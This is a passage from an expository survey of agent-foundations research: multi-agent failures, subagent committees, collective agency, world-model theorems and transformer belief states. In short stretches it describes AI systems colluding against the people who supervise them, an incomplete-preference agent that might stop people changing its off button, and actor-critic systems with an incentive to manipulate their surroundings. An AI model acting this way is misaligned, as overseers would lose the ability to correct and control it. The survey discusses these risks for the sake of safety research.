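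The theory also inherits a problem from the 2018 text. It requires an agent to give every action some probability, because otherwise the agent couldn't calculate what it would learn from taking that action. MIRI's example of an agent that turns right only if a cosmic ray has damaged it shows that an agent can meet this requirement and still have unreasonable expectations. Meulemans and colleagues show what follows if agents treat their actions as evidence, but they don't show that this evidence always leads to good choices.

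### Many people and many systems

Each player in these theories has a clear goal. In practice, the people and organizations that AI systems act for may disagree about what those systems should do. Critch and the machine learning researcher David Krueger treated this as a separate problem in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020). They distinguish four cases, according to whether one or many human parties delegate to one or many AI systems. An organization can count as one party if it is united enough.

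MIRI's robust delegation problem mostly concerns the simplest case, in which one agent builds or trusts one successor. Critch and Krueger argue that this case won't last. Once someone can successfully delegate to a powerful system, others will want a share of control over it, and its creators may disagree about how to use it. The creators will also have reasons to sell copies, and competitors will have reasons to build their own versions.

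Researchers may not need to solve the more complicated cases in advance, because people might manage them with laws and agreements. Governments did this for ozone-damaging chemicals when they signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. But software can act much faster than governments. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, trading programs with competing owners contributed to a sudden fall in the stock market. Someone who fully understands and controls one trading program may still be unable to predict what many of them will do together.

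Critch and Krueger don't predict which of these examples is the better guide, and they recommend preparing for both. This modest conclusion is enough to show that solving robust delegation for one person and one system would leave a further problem.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) divides the possible failures into three classes:

- **Miscoordination:** agents with compatible goals fail to act together, as when two drivers follow different rules about who goes first.
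- **Conflict:** agents with different goals end up with a result that is worse for all of them than one they could have agreed on.
- **Collusion:** agents cooperate when people don't want them to, for example by keeping prices high.

The report also lists seven factors that make such failures more likely:

- information that only some agents have
- effects that spread through networks
- selection pressures
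- unstable dynamics
- problems of commitment and trust
- agency that emerges in groups
- weak security between agents

The third class complicates the case for programs like DUPOC, because two AI systems that can prove they will cooperate could use the same ability to cooperate against the people supposed to supervise them.

Other ways to encourage cooperation don't require agents to read each other's code. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared four of them, using six language models in every combination. They tested the prisoner's dilemma and three other games in which individual and shared interests conflict. The last column below gives one way each method can make cooperation worthwhile with the prisoner's dilemma payoffs above:

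| Method | What it adds | How it can make cooperation pay |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | The same players may meet again | Players punish defection forever, and another round is at least 50% likely each time |
| Reputation | New partners can see a player's record | Future partners defect against players who exploited others |
| Mediator | A third party can choose for the players | It cooperates if both players use it and otherwise defects |
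| Contract | Players agree on payments that depend on their actions | Anyone who defects against a cooperator pays them 2 points |

Without these methods, all six models consistently defected. Contracts and mediators produced the most cooperation. Repetition worked much less well when the models' partners varied. When Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which the more successful models became more common, cooperation increased under the four methods.

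In theory, each method lets rational players reach any outcome that all of them prefer to an equilibrium of the original game. But the methods differ greatly in effectiveness, which shows that the existence of a cooperative equilibrium is weak evidence that agents will find it. The two most effective methods, mediators and contracts, also need someone other than the players to run the mediator or enforce the contract, and people with competing interests have to agree to trust the arrangement.

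## Agents made of smaller agents

If a contract or a mediator makes several players act consistently enough, people can naturally talk about what the group wants, as they already do with companies and countries. The 2018 list mostly treats a part with its own objective, such as a mesa-optimizer, as a threat to the agent that contains it. Later researchers asked when parts with their own goals together count as an agent, and how the goals of the parts and the whole constrain each other.

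### A committee with vetoes

John Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (2019) describes a committee that makes a trade only if no member loses by it. Suppose there are two members and three options:

| Option | Value to member 1 | Value to member 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 1 |

The committee will trade A for C, because member 1 gains and member 2 loses nothing. It won't trade between A and B or between B and C in either direction, because one member would always lose.

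No utility function fits these preferences. If refusing to trade in either direction meant that two options were equally good, B would be worth the same as both A and C. A and C would then be equal too, but the committee prefers C to A. Its preferences are incomplete, but nobody can exploit it through a cycle of trades, because it never accepts a series that ends where it began.

Conversely, if a system has finitely many options and its preferences never go in a circle, we can describe it as a committee of this kind. The smallest number of members needed is called the order dimension of the preferences, which is two here.

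Wentworth's main real-world example was a financial market. Two histories can lead to the same prices but leave different traders rich, and the market will behave differently afterward. The traders would never all agree to move wealth from some of them to others, so the market has no preference between the two distributions.

Wentworth also guessed that people behave roughly like committees of utility maximizers, but the theorem doesn't establish this. It shows that a committee could produce particular preferences, but an agent might also refuse to trade because it lacks the information or time to compare two options. The argument covers only outcomes that are certain, and Wentworth left the extension to uncertain outcomes open.

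### Contracts between the members

By 2023 Wentworth had changed his mind, persuaded by Nate Soares of MIRI. *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* explains that a system nobody can exploit may still lack a utility function, unless we also assume that it doesn't pass up certain gains. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth and David Lorell argue that a committee with incomplete preferences does pass up gains, and that its members can collect them by signing a contract.

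Suppose our committee is equally likely to start with A or B. If it starts with A, it will get one offer to trade for B, and if it starts with B, it will get one offer to trade for C. Before the members know where the committee will start, member 1 can promise not to veto the trade from A to B. Member 2 can promise not to veto the trade from B to C, or to give up that veto with some probability.

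| Contract | Member 1's average | Member 2's average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Both trades always pass | 2 | 1.5 |
| A to B always passes, B to C passes 75% of the time | 1.75 | 1.625 |

Wentworth and Lorell choose the probabilities so that the middle option, here B, comes up as often as before. The contract then only replaces some A outcomes with C. In their example, both members strictly prefer the better option, so both gain. In ours, member 2 values A and C equally and so has no reason to sign. Lowering the second probability to 75% gives member 2 a reason to sign.

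If the members draw the random number when they sign, the committee's preferences are complete from then on. There is a three in four chance that the committee ranks C above B and B above A. Otherwise, it ranks B and C equally, both above A. A utility function can represent either ranking. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that incomplete preferences are unstable, though they offer a sketch rather than a rigorous proof.

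One weak point is the assumption that the members agree about which offers to expect. If member 1 puts the chance of starting with A at 50% and member 2 puts it at 30%, no choice of probabilities appeals to both. They might still benefit from betting on their disagreement, but that would require a more complicated contract.

The contract also has to be binding, because member 1 will lose by keeping the promise if it starts with A. One reader pointed out that contracts can be expensive to make and that bargainers with private information sometimes miss deals that would help them both.

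The argument also assumes that the members plan ahead when they sign but not when they trade. If they planned ahead when trading, they might accept a worse option to swap it later. Wentworth and Lorell think this combination is realistic if a designer, evolution or a training process sets the preferences in advance. They suggest handling members who plan ahead throughout by replacing the value of each option with the value of holding it at a given time, but don't work this out.

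The question matters for AI safety because Elliot Thornley had proposed using incomplete preferences to build systems that people can shut down. Such a system would have no preference about whether someone presses its off button. If agents tend to complete their preferences, the system might develop one.

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) responds with a rule for choosing between whole plans, and derives conditions under which an agent can keep incomplete preferences without accepting sure losses or missing sure gains. This weakens the claim that such an agent must be wasteful. The contract above offers only an average gain, not a sure one, because a committee that starts with B may end up with C, which is worse for member 2. But shutdown depends on what the agent does after choosing a plan. A critic of the rule replied that at that point the agent may behave as if its preferences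 were complete, and might even stop people from changing the state of the button.

### What Kulveit wants from a theory

Jan Kulveit thinks alignment research lacks a critical piece, good mathematics for agents composed of other agents. In *Hierarchical Agency* (2024), written as a conversation with the language model Claude, he compares this gap to the time before game theory, when people knew a lot about conflict from wars and board games but had no common theory of it.

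Kulveit uses Dennett's intentional stance to decide which systems the theory should cover. It has to be useful to treat both the whole and its parts as having beliefs and goals, as with a company and its employees. He has three requirements for the mathematics:

1. Wholes and parts should be the same type of object. If agents vote and the result is a contract, the theory fails, because a contract isn't an agent.
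2. It should be able to describe real situations, including conflict between levels and a whole that gains agency at its parts' expense.
3. Its objects should represent goals and beliefs. Kulveit thinks Cartesian frames are better suited to actions. He prefers active inference, an approach associated with Friston, because it tries to express everything as beliefs.

Wentworth's committee fails the first requirement. Members must have utility functions, and the committee itself lacks one, so it can't become a member of a larger committee of the same kind. A contract that completed its preferences would solve this.

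Kulveit hopes the theory will apply inside AI systems. One part of a model might favor helpful answers and another harmless ones, and how they settle their differences could affect what the model becomes, especially if it prepares its own training data. The same mathematics might help a system serve a person whose desires conflict. Kulveit would also like the theory to describe whether a whole is kind to its parts or suppresses them.

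Someone asked whether the alignment of the agent at the top still matters most. Kulveit replied that the whole need not be more powerful than its parts. For example, a university's tea appreciation society is made of people, but it isn't a particularly strong agent.

All of this describes what a theory should do but doesn't provide one. A reviewer of *Hierarchical Agency* suggested a very simple start: a set of agents has collective intent if some goal and beliefs would make their joint choice the only best one. In a game where two players can each choose heads, tails or a coin flip, the pair has collective intent if both choose heads. If both flip, the pair has no collective intent, because flipping two coins only averages the four fixed combinations, and an average can't be better than all of them. Each player may still have intent individually. For example, a player who wants the coins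 to match might believe that the other will always show the opposite of any fixed choice they make.

This gives a clear answer, but it has the same problem as defining agents as utility maximizers, because two strangers who both happen to choose heads also pass.

### Ngo's scale-free theory

In 2025, Richard Ngo, who had recently left OpenAI, set out a path toward a scale-free theory of intelligent agency, meaning one that describes agents in the same way at every size. In a comment on Kulveit's post, he wrote that "hierarchical" isn't enough, because a theory with three layers that do three different things is hierarchical but not scale-free. He prefers "coalitional", because coalitions usually divide into smaller coalitions, as an alliance divides into countries and then provinces.

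Ngo had already used this idea to question the common prediction that an advanced AI's goals will become more and more systematic until it maximizes one simple thing of no value to people. In *Coalitional agency*, he suggested that AI systems might prevent this themselves, because agents with many different aims have a reason to protect their existing goals.

The 2025 theory is a research program, and Ngo described its ideas as half-formed. According to someone who heard him at a Carnegie Mellon University conference, he has also argued that hard problems require inventing new concepts, that only a group of cooperating subagents can do this robustly, and that AIXI is therefore irrelevant to understanding agency. The last step is doubtful because AIXI already considers many competing hypotheses without having competing goals, so the need for different ideas doesn't by itself show a need for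 different agents.

Another critic argued that a simple scale-free theory will leave out much of what we want to predict. Selection might explain why ants in a colony cooperate, since they survive or die together, and why companies make ten-year investments if competitors can't bankrupt them sooner. But it doesn't explain how millions of people can build a country that starts a space program. This objection suggests that each scale will need facts of its own, though it doesn't rule out a common theory of agents.

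Biology gives some support for looking at several scales at once. Bennett (2024) notes that cells, organs, organisms and ecosystems all adapt, and argues that this helps explain why living things need less data and energy than current AI. Under Bennett's "Law of the Stack", a system's higher layers can adapt only as far as its lower layers allow. This limits what the whole system can do, but doesn't determine whose goals it will pursue.

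The field is also small. *Aligning what?*, part of a survey of AI safety research, places Ngo's and Kulveit's work in an area with an estimated five to ten full-time researchers.

### When every part gains from joining

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025) prove theorems for part of Ngo's program in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*. They treat an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes, with higher probabilities for outcomes the agent favors more. An outcome's value to the agent is the logarithm of its probability. To combine agents, they multiply the agents' probabilities for each outcome, each raised to a power that reflects the agent's weight, and rescale the results to add up to 1. The combined agent is therefore also a probability distribution, which meets Kulveit's first requirement.

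Suppose two parts with equal weights both favor the same outcome:

| Distribution | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part 1 | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| Part 2 | 90% | 2% | 8% |
| The whole | 91.8% | 4.1% | 4.1% |

Part 1's average value, calculated with natural logarithms, is −0.375 under its own distribution and −0.360 under the whole's, so it gains by joining. Part 2 also gains. Their disagreement about the unlikely outcomes leaves more probability for the outcome they both favor.

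Lee and colleagues proved that two parts with different distributions can't both gain if there are only two outcomes. If one part gives an outcome 90% and the other gives it 80%, the whole gives it about 86%, so the more confident part loses. With three or more outcomes, all the parts can gain, but for some sets of parts no choice of weights makes this happen. The parts can never all gain if the whole simply averages their probabilities.

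They also proved that an agent can gain from joining a larger group while one of its own parts loses. This is a precise version of a familiar conflict, in which a person may benefit from a job that leaves too little time for sleep. So we can't check whether a larger group is good for everyone in it by asking only its immediate members.

These results depend on a questionable measure of welfare. Part 1 would do better by this measure if outcome 1 were certain, so its own distribution doesn't maximize its welfare. Lee and colleagues chose the measure because language models are trained to maximize the log-probability of text, but a component of a trained model doesn't necessarily benefit in the same sense. They also show that any distribution can be split into any number of different parts. As with Wentworth's committees, finding such a split is no evidence that the parts exist separately inside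 a network.

Lee and colleagues apply the theory to the "Waluigi effect", in which training a model to behave well can make the opposite behavior easier to bring out. They prove that if we increase the weight of a benevolent component while keeping the model's overall behavior nearly the same, the weight of an opposed component may have to rise too. This holds if there is only one opposed component and none of the other components that agree with the benevolent one lose weight. But safety training is usually meant to change behavior, so the theorem covers only part of what happens in practice. They don't claim to have found these components in a real model.

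### When a group behaves like one agent

A group can act as one agent even if some of its members are worse off for belonging to it. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) therefore ask whether we can predict a group's behavior by treating it as one rational agent with a goal. They start with a detailed causal model of the members and look for a simpler model in which the group is a single agent. The simpler model must also be accurate after an intervention. If we change a member's preferences and then simplify, we should get the same result as if we simplify first and then make the corresponding change to the group.

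They used this to explain the actor-critic system, which Kenton and colleagues' algorithm could count as one agent or two. The actor tries to get high predictions from the critic, and the critic tries to predict accurately, so neither is directly trying to get the reward. Jørgensen and colleagues proved that a one-step version of the system can be validly simplified to a model with a single reward-maximizing agent. The whole system can therefore have an incentive to manipulate its surroundings that we would miss by analyzing the actor and critic separately.

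They also proved a first negative result, that a group can't be an agent in more than a trivial sense if no part would change its own policy in response to changes elsewhere. The result requires that the simple model keep every distinction between the situations the group responds to, and that every change in the simple model correspond to a possible change in the detailed one. There is still no general theory of when collective agents will emerge.

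To measure partial cases, Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who voted on how much their countries would pollute. They changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as an agent. The baseline prediction was no change.

| Voting method | Error with countries as agents | Baseline error | Improvement |
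|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

VCG charges voters for the effect of their votes on everyone else, so that they gain nothing by exaggerating. Without a mechanism like this, adding up the members' stated values can lead to the wrong choice. In our committee, the totals are 3 for A, 3 for B and 4 for C, but member 2 could get B chosen by claiming to value it at 5.

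Under the random dictator method, one citizen chosen by chance decides for the whole country. Lee and colleagues compare averaging probabilities to this method, and their parts can't all gain when probabilities are averaged. The two results are about different things, however, since a group could be easy to predict and still bad for its members. Some of the error in the last row may also come from the random choice of citizen, which is hard to predict whether or not the country is an agent.

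The researchers deliberately kept the simulation simple. They gave every citizen's utility function the same mathematical form and assumed that form for the countries too, so real countries could be much harder to describe this way.

### Harm that doesn't depend on particular agents

A group can also do great harm without having a goal. Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) tells several stories in which AI leads to human extinction but no single person or machine is the cause. A robust agent-agnostic process continues in much the same way no matter which agents carry out its parts. Critch gives wars and economies as examples. In one story, automated companies trade with each other until they form a "production web" that no longer needs people, and competitive pressure keeps it going.

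Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the idea and comments under the username tkgilbert, says we can explain such processes better by roles than by particular agents. In a market, for example, asking whether there are monopolies and how regulation works may be more useful than studying what any one company decides.

A reader of Critch's post asked where a company that really served its shareholders would go wrong, since it could be fully automated, trade with the other companies and produce as efficiently as possible, and still spend its resources as its shareholders wished.

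Jørgensen and colleagues' simulation of countries suggests part of an answer. Suppose each of five countries gets a payoff of 12*q* − *q*² − *Q*² from emitting *q* units of pollution, where *Q* is their total emissions. If each country does what is best for its own citizens given what the others do, each emits 1 unit and gets −14. Each would get 0 if nobody polluted, and about 1.4 if each emitted 0.23 units.

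Each of the five governments is aligned with its own citizens, but together they produce a result that none of them wants. Replacing one government with another that serves its citizens equally well doesn't change that result. Even if one country stops polluting completely, the other four will each increase their emissions to 1.2 units, and the total will fall only from 5 to 4.8. *A Phylogeny of Agents* makes a related point about an automated company, which could be aligned or misaligned depending on what kind of agent we take it to be.

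The example shows that Critch's kind of process is possible, but not that it would lead to extinction. The countries could do much better with an enforceable agreement, and shareholders who saw the danger could press for one. Critch's stories are plausible conjectures about what happens if competition moves faster than such agreements. His definition is informal, so we can't yet measure how robust a process is or calculate how many participants would have to change to stop it.

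## What competent behavior implies about internal structure

The actor-critic system shows that behavior can mislead us about what is inside a system. In 2019, the year after the list appeared, Garrabrant asked whether, and when, agent-like behavior implies agent-like architecture.

Garrabrant didn't think the question was well specified. Part of the task was to find definitions that would make the answer "yes" without making it trivial. He suggested that an agent-like architecture might consist of a world model, a goal, and a search for outputs that the model predicts will achieve the goal. A world model here means information in a system that can be used to predict how the system's surroundings respond to actions.

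According to *Agent structure problem*, a short history of the idea, the question became better known when Wentworth restated it. In *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, Wentworth asks whether a system that reliably steers distant parts of the world into a small range of states very probably contains a world model and a search process.

### The giant lookup table

A system can behave competently without containing a model, a goal or a search process. For any program that acts well over a limited time, a table listing an action for every possible sequence of observations can produce exactly the same behavior.

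*Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* suggests excluding lookup tables by limiting the length of a system's description. If an agent observes one bit at each step, its table needs 2<sup>100</sup> rows, or about 10<sup>30</sup>, for the 100th step alone. A program that works out its actions from a model of the world can be far shorter.

Training also makes a pure table unlikely. A training run that covered a trillion of these sequences would fill in only about one row in 10<sup>18</sup>, so a system that acts well in the remaining cases must be using some regularity in the world. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) similarly argues that a system relying on a table can respond to an unfamiliar input or goal only by crudely interpolating between rows.

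These are reasons to expect some structure, but not necessarily the structure of an agent. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* doesn't offer a theorem or even a conjecture, because nobody had defined "agent structure" precisely enough to state one.

Garrabrant himself replied by asking where the table came from. Perhaps the only way to find a table that acts like an agent is to search for it with an agent-like process. In the longer version of his claim, the agent-like architecture must be in the program, in its causal history, or in whatever process brought the program to our attention. For example, the Sphex wasp repeats the same routine whenever it meets the same stimulus, but evolution selected that routine.

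The longer version is harder to refute but less useful to someone inspecting a trained network. If the search happened during training, the finished network might contain no search.

### A theorem about world models

Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's good regulator theorem of 1970 proves that, under its assumptions, the best regulator always responds to the same state in the same way. The theorem counts this fixed response as a model, so even a regulator that takes the same action in every state would count as a model. This is a much weaker result than the theorem's title, "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system", which is often used to summarize it.

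Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a stronger result. They make four assumptions about the environment:

- It has finitely many states, and the agent can see which one it is in.
- The odds of each next state depend only on the current state and action, and never change.
- The agent has at least two actions.
- Some sequence of actions can take the agent from any state to any other.

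The agent is a policy that receives a goal and always picks the same action for that goal in a given situation. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, each of which the agent must reach either immediately, at the next step, or eventually. A goal can also offer a choice of sequences, such as "carry out these five repairs in order, or find an engineer". The depth of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence, so the example has a depth of five.

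For every goal of depth *n* or less, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. This requirement is called a regret bound. If δ is 0.2 and the best policy would succeed half the time, the agent must succeed at least 40% of the time.

Let *p* be the true probability that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state. Richens and colleagues proved that, for *n* above 1, the agent's policy determines an estimate *p̂* with

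|*p̂* − *p*| ≤ √( 2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

Making the goals four times as deep roughly halves the possible error. For any δ below 1, increasing *n* can make the error as small as we like, so even an agent that often fails must encode an accurate model if it meets the bound on deep enough goals. When δ is small and *n* is large, the error shrinks faster, roughly as δ/√*n* + 1/*n*.

The limit is less informative for rare events. If *p* is 0.001 and *n* is 201, the error can be about 0.003, three times the probability. An agent can therefore meet the requirement while knowing almost nothing about such events.

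### Reading a probability from an agent's choices

The proof is a procedure for extracting the model. Suppose pushing a jammed door gets a robot through 30% of the time, and the robot can always return to try again. We don't know the 30% figure and want to learn it from the robot's choices.

We give the robot the goal of pushing the door 100 times and winning one of two bets. It chooses a bet with its first action. Pressing a left button means it must get through at most *k* times, and pressing a right button means it must get through more than *k* times. The procedure is then:

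1. Set *k* to 1 and see which button the robot presses.
2. Keep raising *k* by 1 until the robot first chooses "at most *k*".
3. Subtract one half from that *k* and divide by 100.
4. Repeat with other states, actions and outcomes to recover the whole model.

| *k* | Chance of at most *k* successes | Chance of more than *k* | Better bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 16% | 84% | More than *k* |
| 29 | 46% | 54% | More than *k* |
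| 30 | 55% | 45% | At most *k* |
| 35 | 88% | 12% | At most *k* |

A robot that always picks the better bet switches at 30, which gives an estimate of 0.295. We can infer which bet it prefers from its first action, so we never have to watch it push the door. Each of the 100 trials has two subgoals, one for pushing the door and one for the result. The first button press adds one more, for a total depth of 201.

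A less competent robot may pick the worse bet, but only if the two chances are close enough for it to stay within its regret bound. The next table shows how far this can move the switch:

| δ | Where the robot may first switch | Our estimate | Largest error the theorem allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 0.295 | 0.046 |
| 0.2 | 29 to 31 | 0.285 to 0.305 | 0.051 |
| 0.5 | 28 to 32 | 0.275 to 0.315 | 0.065 |
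| 0.9 | 24 to 36 | 0.235 to 0.355 | 0.145 |

Even in the last row, where the robot may do only a tenth as well as possible, its choices reveal the probability to within about 0.07.

Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. With goals up to depth 50, the average error was 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps of experience and 0.034 for agents trained on 10,000. Increasing the depth to 600 only reduced the less experienced agents' error to 0.155. This makes sense, because the procedure can only recover what an agent has learned.

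The extraction procedure worked well for the experienced agents, even though all the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's regret bound. But Richens and colleagues built these agents to plan with an explicit model, so the experiment only tests the procedure. It doesn't show that agents trained without a model develop one.

### Information without a separate model

The theorem doesn't rule out lookup tables. The 20-state environment has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. With 100 values of *k* for each, a table of 200,000 entries could list the best first action for every bet. Another 400 entries could give directions from any state to any other. An agent following this table would make the best possible choice every time, and we could read the probabilities from it as easily as from any other agent.

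So the theorem shows that the information must be somewhere in the policy, but not that the agent has a distinct component that stores it or uses it to plan. Richens and colleagues acknowledge this. Whoever or whatever filled in the table also needed the information, which fits Garrabrant's longer version. A model with 2,000 probabilities would be about a hundredth the size of the table, so a limit on size could still favor systems that store the model and work out their bets from it.

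A reader of Wentworth's post argued that even efficient-looking agents need not keep their world model separate from their planning. An agent could start with a rough plan, sample some possible world models, adjust the plan slightly in response, and repeat. It would eventually reach the same plan as an agent that first settled on a model, but its overall picture of the world would not be stored anywhere in memory. The reader expected this method to take more computation, and thought it would be interesting to prove that the most efficient version has to separate modeling from planning.

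Agents with only one-step goals don't need a world model even in the weaker sense. Such an agent has to know which action makes the desired outcome most likely, but not how likely. It makes the same choice whether two actions succeed 30% and 20% of the time or 90% and 10%. Richens and colleagues proved that if an agent is optimal only for one-step goals, its policy puts no limit on any particular probability.

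"General Agents Need World Models" concludes that there is "no model-free path to general agents". This is right if it means that a general agent's policy must encode a model of its environment, but engineers don't have to build that model in. The theorem concerns a dualistic agent, which is separate from its environment, so it doesn't cover an agent that has to model itself as part of the world.

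Its regret bound is also demanding. *World Models in Pieces* shows that no agent can be uniformly reliable on all possible goals in a complex environment. It proposes using carefully designed tasks to certify which transitions the agent models accurately, such as what happens when it opens a key door.

### Agents that randomize or can't see everything

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random, provided δ is below one half. The limit is needed because an agent that tosses a coin between the two bets always has at least half the best possible chance of winning, even though its choices reveal nothing.

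Cifuentes also found simpler bets that work for agents that don't randomize. We can ask the robot whether it would rather bet on getting through the door on one try or on failing several times in a row. If its chance of getting through is 30%, it should prefer to bet on three failures in a row (34% likely) but not on four (24%). These two answers alone put *p* between about 0.28 and 0.32.

Cifuentes's extension to agents with limited observations holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. The agent can place its bet, then move at random until it has made enough attempts, and it may win without ever finding out. The bet still depends on *p* because the goal refers to the true states. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an agent that saw the same thing everywhere could be optimal without knowing any of the probabilities.

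*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) takes this second approach and defines bets by future observations. It also requires the agent to do well only on average, so the agent can fail completely at a few goals.

A simple bet on whether an event will happen reveals little about the probability an agent assigns to it, because the agent should bet "yes" whether that probability is 60% or 90%. Nayebi therefore has the agent choose between betting on the event and taking a lottery ticket with a known chance of winning. If the agent prefers the event to a 65% ticket but prefers a 75% ticket to the event, it is treating the event's probability as between 65% and 75%. With ten evenly spaced tickets, the typical error in this estimate is at most about 0.05 for a perfect agent.

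The most important result is that an agent must remember something about the past to win more than half of certain bets. Suppose an agent sees the same thing in two situations, but because of what happened earlier, an event has an 80% chance in one and a 20% chance in the other. An agent that remembers what happened earlier wins 80% of its bets. An agent whose memory is the same in both situations has to bet the same way in both, so it wins 50% on average.

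*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) studies a related case, in which nobody tells the agent which environment it is in. The agent has to infer this from its own experience and remember the result, but it needs to remember only the distinctions that its tasks test.

### Belief states inside a transformer

These theorems establish that some information must be present, but not what form it takes inside a network. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) predicted the form and then looked for it. A transformer is the kind of network behind most language models. Its residual stream is a list of numbers at each position in the text, which every layer reads and adds to.

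Shai and colleagues generated training data from processes with hidden states. Their simplest illustration repeats a cycle of three steps: it prints 0, then 1, then a random bit. Someone who starts reading partway through doesn't know which step comes next. Their belief state is the probability they give to each possibility, and the rules of probability determine how it should change with each new bit:

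| Bits seen so far | Next step prints 0 | Next step prints 1 | Next step is random | Chance that the next bit is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

We can draw each belief state as a point in a triangle, where the corners represent certainty about the next step and the center represents knowing nothing. To predict well, a predictor must know the process and also keep track of where in the process it is.

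In the main experiment, Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and outputs A, B or C. Its belief states form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. They recorded the 64 numbers in the transformer's final residual stream for every possible input. They then used linear regression to find the two-dimensional projection of these numbers that best matched the correct belief states, and the fractal appeared in it.

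A regression with 64 inputs might produce a pattern by accident, so they ran several checks. The fractal emerged gradually during training. It also appeared when they fitted the regression to 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the regression placed every point near the center of the triangle.

A second experiment tested whether the network keeps more information than predicting the next token requires. In the table above, the reader gives the next bit an even chance of being 1 after seeing nothing, after "1, 0" and after "0, 1", but its predictions for later bits differ among the three cases. Shai and colleagues used a process with many more such cases. It prints two random bits and then a third that is 1 exactly when the first two differ, and it has 36 belief states.

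This time the pattern was missing from the final layer but appeared when all the layers were combined. Distances between the correct belief states accounted for 95% of the variation in distances between the network's representations of them, while differences in next-token predictions accounted for only 31%. The network had therefore kept information about tokens beyond the next one. It could lose that information by the last layer, which only has to predict the next token.

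This is good evidence that training can produce a structure that theory predicts in detail. A transformer can look back at all earlier tokens, so it could work out each prediction afresh instead of representing beliefs about the whole future. But the regression, like the probes in the maze study, shows only that the information is present, not that the network relies on it. Shai and colleagues also knew the hidden process exactly, which nobody does for ordinary text. And their networks only predict, so the result is evidence about the beliefs in an agent-like architecture, but not about goals or search.

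Prediction becomes more complicated when a system's outputs affect what it sees next. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes world models of the environment, of the agent, and of the two together. It uses computational mechanics, the theory behind Shai and colleagues' prediction. An agent that never takes certain actions doesn't need to predict what those actions would do. In one of the paper's examples, a full model of the environment needs infinitely many states, but a model of what can happen with a particular agent in it needs only finitely many.

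A model like that could perfectly predict what happens under an agent's present behavior and still be no help in predicting what would happen if the agent behaved differently. The agents in Richens and colleagues' theorem can't rely on such a model, because their goals can require them to try any action in any state.

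## How training forms the structure of a network

Many different networks could hold the information that a capable agent needs, and the theorems about such agents don't predict which one training will find, or when. On this point, MIRI's text warns only that a search over a rich enough space may return a mesa-optimizer. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed for statistical models, allows more specific predictions by connecting what a learner finds to the shape of the space it searches.

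### Solutions with room to move

A network's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts to lower the loss, which measures how badly the network does on average. In a simple statistical model, such as a straight line fitted to some points, any move away from the best setting of the parameters raises the loss, but in a neural network many moves leave it unchanged. Suppose a tiny network multiplies its input by a weight *a* and then by a weight *b*, and the right output is six times the input. The weights 2 and 3 give the right output, as do 1 and 6, and we can move gradually from one pair to the other without raising the loss at any point.

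The learning coefficient, written λ, measures how much room of this kind there is around a solution. The nearby settings whose loss is within a small amount ε of the solution's fill some volume. As ε shrinks, that volume shrinks roughly in proportion to ε<sup>λ</sup>.

| Loss near the solution | Size of the set within ε | λ |
|---|---|---|
| *w*² | A length proportional to ε<sup>1/2</sup> | 1/2 |
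| *w*⁴, which is flatter at the bottom | A length proportional to ε<sup>1/4</sup> | 1/4 |
| *u*² + *w*² | A disk with an area proportional to ε | 1 |
| (*ab* − 6)², as in the tiny network | A strip with a width proportional to ε<sup>1/2</sup> | 1/2 |

The last two rows both have two parameters, but the tiny network has half the learning coefficient because its parameters can move freely along the strip. In an ordinary model with *d* parameters, λ is *d*/2. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, explains that in models like neural networks λ is at most *d*/2 and often less. In this theory, a solution is simpler if its learning coefficient is smaller, regardless of how many parameters it has. Halving ε shrinks the set to about a thousandth of its size if λ is 10 and to about a quadrillionth if λ is 50, so training has to set the parameters far more precisely when λ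 is larger.

### When more data changes the answer

The theory describes a Bayesian learner that shifts its probability among settings of the parameters as examples come in. After *n* examples, the probability of a region of settings is proportional to e<sup>−F</sup>, where

F ≈ *n*L + λ log *n*.

L is the average loss per example at the region's best setting, λ is the learning coefficient there, and the logarithm is natural. F is the free energy, and the learner favors the region where F is lowest.

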